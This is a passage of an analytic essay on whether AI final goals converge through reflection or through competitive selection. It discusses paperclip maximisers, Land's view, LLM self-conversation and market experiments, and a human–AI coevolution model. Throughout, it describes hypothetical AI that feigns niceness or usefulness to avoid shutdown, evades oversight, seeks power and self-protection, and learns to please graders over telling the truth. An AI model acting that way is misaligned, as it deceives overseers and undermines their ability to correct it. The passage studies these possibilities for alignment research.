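Suppose a paperclip maximiser asks what purpose its goal serves and correctly concludes that it serves none. The maximiser would reject the goal for this reason only if it cared whether the goal had a justification, and it cares only about the number of paperclips.

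Totschnig argues that an AI would change its goal whether values come from the objective world, the AI's own reason, its evolution or its subjective will. The last possibility is awkward for his argument, because if values come from an agent's own will and the agent wills that there be paperclips, that goal already has the only kind of support it could have.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) takes him to mean that a system's values would control how it changes its goals. If that is right, those values are the things the system wants for their own sake, so they are its final goals in the sense used here. A machine that gives up paperclips because they don't serve knowledge has changed an instrumental goal, and we can then ask whether anything would make it give up knowledge.

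Some agents might still work as Totschnig describes. People sometimes lose interest in a project when they can't see the point, and an AI that learned from human writing might too. His argument makes it plausible that an agent *could* reconsider any final goal, but his claim about paperclip maximisers requires every sufficiently general intelligence to work this way. And an agent that dropped paperclips because they seemed pointless wouldn't necessarily start to care about people.

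### Values that don't settle how to reflect

Many people's values are less definite than a paperclip maximiser's. A common suggestion is that such a person really values whatever she would value under ideal conditions, for example if she knew all the facts and had thought them through. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that this usually doesn't give a definite answer, because there are many ways to idealise someone and her values don't determine which one to use.

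A person's beliefs, habits and desires are mixed together. We can't tell a good way of idealising her from a bad one by checking whether it preserves her values, because the idealisation is supposed to tell us what those values are. This problem doesn't arise for a machine that stores its goal separately from its beliefs, because we can give it more knowledge without changing the goal.

One option is to give an agent full information and see what she wants. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light that present-day Carlsmith can't understand. This vast mind describes the patterns as a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. It may have seen something wonderful, or its values may have changed into ones alien to his. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns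 most of its readers into egoists. An altruist would probably say after reading it that it had helped her see more clearly, but if she knows its effect beforehand, she has to decide whether reading it would be part of learning the facts or a kind of brainwashing.

Perhaps an agent should reflect in whatever way she now thinks best, though she may be undecided about which way that is, and the method she prefers today could be a mistake. If she instead uses the method that her ideal self would choose, she needs to know which ideal self to ask. Almost any process can produce a person who approves of it. For example, someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

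The voting method can change the result even if everyone's values stay the same. Suppose an agent makes nine copies of itself, which read different books and then vote on its final goal. Four rank knowledge first, then beauty, then pleasure. Three rank beauty first, then pleasure, then knowledge. The other two rank pleasure first, then beauty, then knowledge. If the goal with the most first choices wins, the agent will pursue knowledge. If the copies instead eliminate the goal with the fewest first choices and vote again, the two that preferred pleasure will switch to beauty, which then wins by five votes to four. The copies could vote on which method to use, but they would need a method for that vote too.

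Carlsmith allows that different methods might converge, or at least rule some things out. For instance, he doubts that many idealised versions of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible. He concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and can't just discover what a better version of themselves would say. He would even let a friend reject his ideal self if it turned out to resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain.

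This argument is about what has authority over a person, and an AI will end up with some values whether or not they have any authority. But the argument also implies that the outcome of reflection is harder to predict. If an agent's values don't determine how it should reflect, small things like what it reads first may determine which values it ends up with, and two copies of the same agent could end up with different ones.

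### Language models in long conversations

Language models provide a little evidence about what happens when artificial systems reflect at length. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and safety, describes conversations between two instances of the same model. Researchers gave the instances very open prompts, such as a statement that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then tended to thank each other profusely and move on to spiritual or poetic themes, and some conversations ended in emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

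The researchers also counted words in 200 conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. The pattern also appeared outside open-ended chats. In automated safety tests that gave models particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached a similar state within 50 turns.

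Both speakers were copies of one model with the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether agents with different values would agree, and it doesn't show that reflective minds in general tend towards this state. Each reply also becomes part of what the other instance responds to, which can magnify a slight tendency. If a theme takes up 2% of the first turn and its share grows by a tenth each turn, it will take up about 32% of the thirtieth.

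The conversations also don't show what either instance would give up for these themes. A model can talk about cosmic unity for 30 turns and then, in a new conversation, help someone with a spreadsheet exactly as it would have before. The 13% figure is slightly better evidence, because in those cases the models had something else to do. Even there, the change could be goal drift that a new conversation would undo.

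*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' moral judgements when they reasoned alone and when they talked in groups of two or three. The models considered dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, all six rated the harm as more acceptable in a group. Discussion can therefore move models' stated values in a common direction. But stated ratings may not match what a model would do, and models that learned from similar human arguments might well respond to discussion in similar ways.

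A better experiment would train otherwise similar models to have clearly different values, let them deliberate separately, and then offer them choices in which acting on their new values meant giving up something they used to want. If they made the same choices, and kept making them in new conversations, that would be some evidence that reflection makes final goals converge.

Reflection can change an agent's final goals if they are vague or in conflict, or if the agent wants some justification for them. The result depends on where the agent starts and how it reflects, so there is little reason to expect all agents to end up with the same goals. A paperclip maximiser with a clear goal and no interest in justifying it would have no reason to revise it.

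## Which final goals selection and competition favour

Even if no agent ever revises its final goal, competition can change which goals are common. Suppose 100 machines each have a different final goal, and the ten that grow fastest end up owning nearly all the factories. Nearly all production then serves those ten machines' goals.

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal success in leaving copies. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems would come to meet these conditions. He expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and protect themselves. This is mainly a prediction about behaviour, and the same behaviour can serve different final goals. A system might protect itself because survival is its final goal, or because surviving lets it make paperclips.

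### Land's claim that means become ends

The philosopher Nick Land makes the bolder claim that an agent's only real final goals are to protect itself, gather resources and become more capable. He starts from Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives an agent reason to do these things. Most people who accept this point regard these drives as means to some further end, but Land replies that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", as quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

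In another passage that Pollack quotes, Land supports this by claiming that every final goal found in nature came about through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value". On this view, something that began as a means, such as helping an ally who would help you back, grows until people want it for its own sake. Pollack finds this plausible for values like loyalty and honour.

But overgrowth is a claim about where final goals come from. Someone who keeps a difficult promise to a dead friend, when nobody would find out if she broke it, isn't pursuing survival or resources, even if loyalty once helped her ancestors survive and gain resources. If loyalty, honour and justice all began as means, overgrowth has produced many different ends. It doesn't explain why intelligent agents would all end up with the same few.

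Land also has a version of the Gandhi pill story, in which the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee until he takes it. Land thinks refusing such pills is unsustainable in the long run, because agents that accept them will win.

Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't always refuse the pill either. If the pill would let it make ten times as many paperclips but had a 30% chance of erasing its goal, it could expect to make seven times as many by taking the pill. It would still prefer a safer pill, but finding one takes time, so having a goal to protect would slow it down.

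### The running costs of a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, turns Land's view into an argument about such disadvantages. It claims that when agents improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those that value intelligence for its own sake have an advantage. The winners would use their intelligence to gain more of it, and wouldn't care about people or paperclips.

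A paperclip maximiser has to learn as much science as its rivals, and it also has to keep its idea of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes. It has to go on wanting paperclips after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in its training, and it has to reject changes that would make its motives more adaptable. According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser could do this extra work, but would probably lose a ruthless competition against agents that don't have to.

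A small disadvantage can matter a great deal if it lasts. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of agent, and one kind grows 1% more than the other in every round. After n rounds the faster kind outnumbers the slower by

1.01ⁿ

to 1. That is only 2.7 to 1 after 100 rounds, but about 145 to 1 after 500.

### Pursuing the same things as means

The standard reply is that the paperclip maximiser doesn't have to grow more slowly than a curious agent. Yudkowsky points out that it can do science "for now", and pretend to be nice, because it sees that this will lead to more paperclips later. A critic who says it will fall behind for lack of curiosity is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the maximiser does. If curiosity helps, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser will know this too, and will do as much research as a curious agent would.

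In that case the two kinds of agent grow at the same rate, and after 500 rounds the ratio is still 1 to 1. More generally, if they multiply by g₁ and g₂ in each round, the ratio after n rounds is

(g₁ / g₂)ⁿ

times what it was at the start. An agent's final goal makes a difference here only if it changes how the agent behaves and so how fast it grows. When two goals lead to the same behaviour, selection can't favour either.

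*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that competition may select for traits that are largely independent of an agent's assigned goals but affect how it pursues them. For instance, an agent that buys supplies for a hospital and one that buys them for a casino might both become ruthless negotiators.

The reply works only if the paperclip maximiser is patient. If it turns some of its resources into paperclips every round, it has less left to grow with. But waiting lets it make more paperclips later. If its resources double each round and it could make one paperclip today, it could make 1,024 after ten rounds. Competition therefore favours patient agents over impatient ones, whether they want paperclips or staples. If the competition never ends, a patient maximiser may never make any paperclips, in which case it will behave just like an agent that wants growth for its own sake.

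However, some goals can't be postponed. An agent that wants the people alive today to stay alive has to feed them in every round. If this uses up 1% of its size each time, rivals will outnumber it 145 to 1 after 500 rounds, even though it understands why growth matters. So competition can work against particular final goals, and it works against care for living people more than against a desire for paperclips in the distant future.

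### Whether the cost difference is real

The April 2026 essay accepts the standard reply that an agent can do science without valuing science for its own sake, but says this doesn't settle whether the agent's motives will survive reflection, new ontologies and surprises. The dispute is therefore over whether a narrow goal is harder to keep.

Some of the extra work that a goal like making paperclips requires probably takes a smaller share of an agent's resources as the agent grows, because working out what counts as a paperclip takes about the same effort however many factories the agent owns. Suppose this work takes 1% of the agent's resources in the first round, and those resources double each round. It then takes 0.5% in the second round, 0.25% in the third and so on, which never adds up to more than about 2%, however long the race lasts. A rival that didn't have to do this work would therefore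 never get more than about 2% ahead.

The burden has to grow with the agent to produce a ratio like 145 to 1. The work of supervision might grow this way, since every new factory may need a program to run it, and the agent has to check that each program shares its goal. But an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake has to check its programs too, or they might spend its resources on something else. It also has to decide what counts as intelligence as its world-model changes, which may be no easier than deciding what counts as a paperclip.

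Only an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip these checks altogether. The best case for Land's view is that such reckless agents, which take every pill, might grow faster than careful ones. But some of the pills will make an agent worse at growing. And if the reckless agents do win, they will win because they didn't protect any goal, which is different from valuing intelligence for its own sake.

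Nobody has measured these disadvantages in competing superintelligences. The essay lists findings that would count against it, such as models keeping their exact training targets through large changes of ontology, self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they inherit, and agents that pursue intelligence regularly losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.

### Whether the cleverest agents win

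The essay argues that intelligence helps in every environment, whereas a claw helps only in some. One commenter replies that ants do extremely well without much intelligence. Very small programs that replicate using almost no resources, and copy useful tricks from one another, might beat much cleverer ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The author answers that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is probably true of ants, but programs might adapt much faster.

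Thinking also uses energy and equipment that an agent could use to grow. Suppose an agent that devotes 20% of its resources to becoming more intelligent grows by 5% a round, and one that devotes 40% grows by only 4%. If both kinds start in equal numbers, the first outnumbers the second by about 120 to 1 after 500 rounds. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake has a reason to keep increasing it even when the resources would produce more growth elsewhere, while an agent that wants it only as a means will stop. In these conditions, selection favours the agent that treats intelligence as a means.

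In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which competition led to less thinking. Each population had 20 agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

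In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). A third population had no money at all, and the researchers replaced two of its agents at random in each round. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
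|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the second market, an agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used 160 tokens lost 60 units a round and lasted until the seventeenth. Prompts that told the model not to write out its working therefore spread, and accuracy collapsed because the model needed that written working to get the sums right. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

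The agents never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned this. Rewording the prompts doesn't explain it alone, since accuracy tended to rise when prompts were reworded without selection. The experiment shows that a market can select against careful reasoning when reasoning is expensive and nobody checks the answers. But arithmetic is not the rich environment that the April 2026 essay discusses. The underlying model also never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that competition altered any agent's final goal.

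### One agent may win first

Selection takes time, and one agent might gain control before selection has much effect. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has 1,000 times the resources of a rival that grows 1% faster per round. The rival needs about 694 rounds to catch up, or more than 13 years if a round lasts a week. If the maximiser can shut the rival down before then, the rival's faster growth doesn't matter.

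The April 2026 essay treats this as the strongest objection to its argument. It answers that the winner still has to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which take a lot of intelligence. The essay also calls it implausible that an agent could reflect well enough to defeat everyone else but never notice that its goal is an accident of training.

But the winner can use intelligence as a means to all of these things. It may notice where its goal came from and not mind. Once it has no rivals, being 1% less efficient than a hypothetical competitor no longer threatens it. The remaining danger is that its copies diverge and compete with one another, which is one reason to police them.

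### What people came to want

Human evolution is the main real example of selection producing intelligent agents. It selected people for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception, join monasteries and study abstract mathematics. So selection can produce an intelligent agent that doesn't want what it was selected for.

The April 2026 essay takes this as weak evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley has become a wish to map radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status has led people to build rockets. But the essay acknowledges that people still care about dinner and flirting. The new interests also vary widely. Someone who ruins her life over chess isn't obviously seeking more intelligence, and neither is a monk who has taken a vow of silence.

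One explanation for why evolution turned means into ends is that early animals couldn't work out that eating would help them leave descendants, so they ate enough only if they wanted food for its own sake. An agent that can work out what food is for doesn't need a separate desire for it. The overgrown means Land describes are therefore most likely in agents that can't yet plan well. An AI system early in its training might come to want information or resources for their own sake before it could see what they were for, and then protect those goals once it was more capable.

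However, the comparison with evolution may be misleading. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals learn throughout their lives but lose what they have learned when they die, and each generation only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. Pope is writing about capabilities, but this difference from AI training matters for goals too. Training directly adjusts the network that does an AI system's thinking, so it can change a bad goal much sooner than evolution could, provided that the goal leads to behaviour that scores badly.

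### When people decide which systems survive

For now, people choose which AI systems to copy and which to turn off. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that this selects AI for usefulness, so we shouldn't expect it to acquire the desire for control that natural selection gave animals. The paper predicts that AI will be submissive or sycophantic instead, and warns about chatbots that agree with people who are losing touch with reality.

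This is a reasonable account of what people reward today. But a paperclip maximiser would also try to be useful if people could turn it off, so its usefulness wouldn't reveal its final goal. The argument also depends on people continuing to decide which systems survive.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when selection favours AI that helps people. In the model, an AI system that helps people uses resources it could have used to copy itself. If the benefits go to people in general, rival systems share in whatever those people then do for AI, so the helpers have no advantage. But systems of the same family share infrastructure and can all fail together. If people then restore mainly the systems that helped them, helping improves a family's chance of recovering.

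In a simplified example, a system that helps leaves one copy in a normal round, and a system that doesn't help leaves two. After nine normal rounds, everything fails at once in the tenth, and people restore only the systems that helped in that round. The table gives each family's size as a multiple of its starting size.

| Share of the family that helps | After nine normal rounds | After the failure |
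|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 0 |
| One in five | 198 | 40 |
| Half | 38 | 19 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Of these families, the one in which one in five systems helps does best. But if people restored systems without checking which had helped, or if systems could restore themselves, helping would only slow a family down. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no helping at all when people's judgement is too inaccurate or when systems are too good at recovering without people.

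Human control can also fail in the model. If people evaluate AI systems imperfectly and punish bad behaviour harshly, selection can favour systems that only appear to behave well or that evade control. If people establish good behaviour by restricting which systems can run, that behaviour gradually erodes after they lift the restrictions, unless something else still rewards it.

These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions. They are also about behaviour. A system might help people because it cares about them or because it wants them to restore it, and selection acts on both in the same way. The difference would show only once the system could recover without people. A system that cared about them might then keep helping and fall behind systems that stopped.

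### Training as selection among goals

Training also selects by behaviour. Developers reward some outputs, and training changes the model so that it produces more of them. If two final goals would lead to the same outputs on every training task, the rewards can't favour one over the other, though a bias towards simpler goals might.

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 questions, and it could acquire either the goal of answering truthfully or the goal of pleasing the person who grades its answers. The grader is right on 990 questions, so both goals lead to the same answers there. On the other ten, the grader holds a false belief, so a model that aims to please scores ten more points, and training favours that goal. If the developers correct the grading of those ten questions, training favours truthfulness instead, and if they remove the questions, the scores favour neither goal.

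Good results on a safety test don't establish that a model has good final goals. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training might improve a model's results on such tests without changing its underlying motives. To tell two possible goals apart, developers need to test the model in situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour, including unusual situations that training didn't cover.

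Selection can therefore affect the content of final goals, but only where different goals lead to different behaviour while the selection lasts. Competition works against impatient agents and against goals that constantly use up resources, possibly including care for living people. Its results depend heavily on who or what decides which agents survive. It does not favour agents that want paperclips over agents that want staples, and there is little evidence that it favours agents that want intelligence for its own sake over patient agents that want it as a means.
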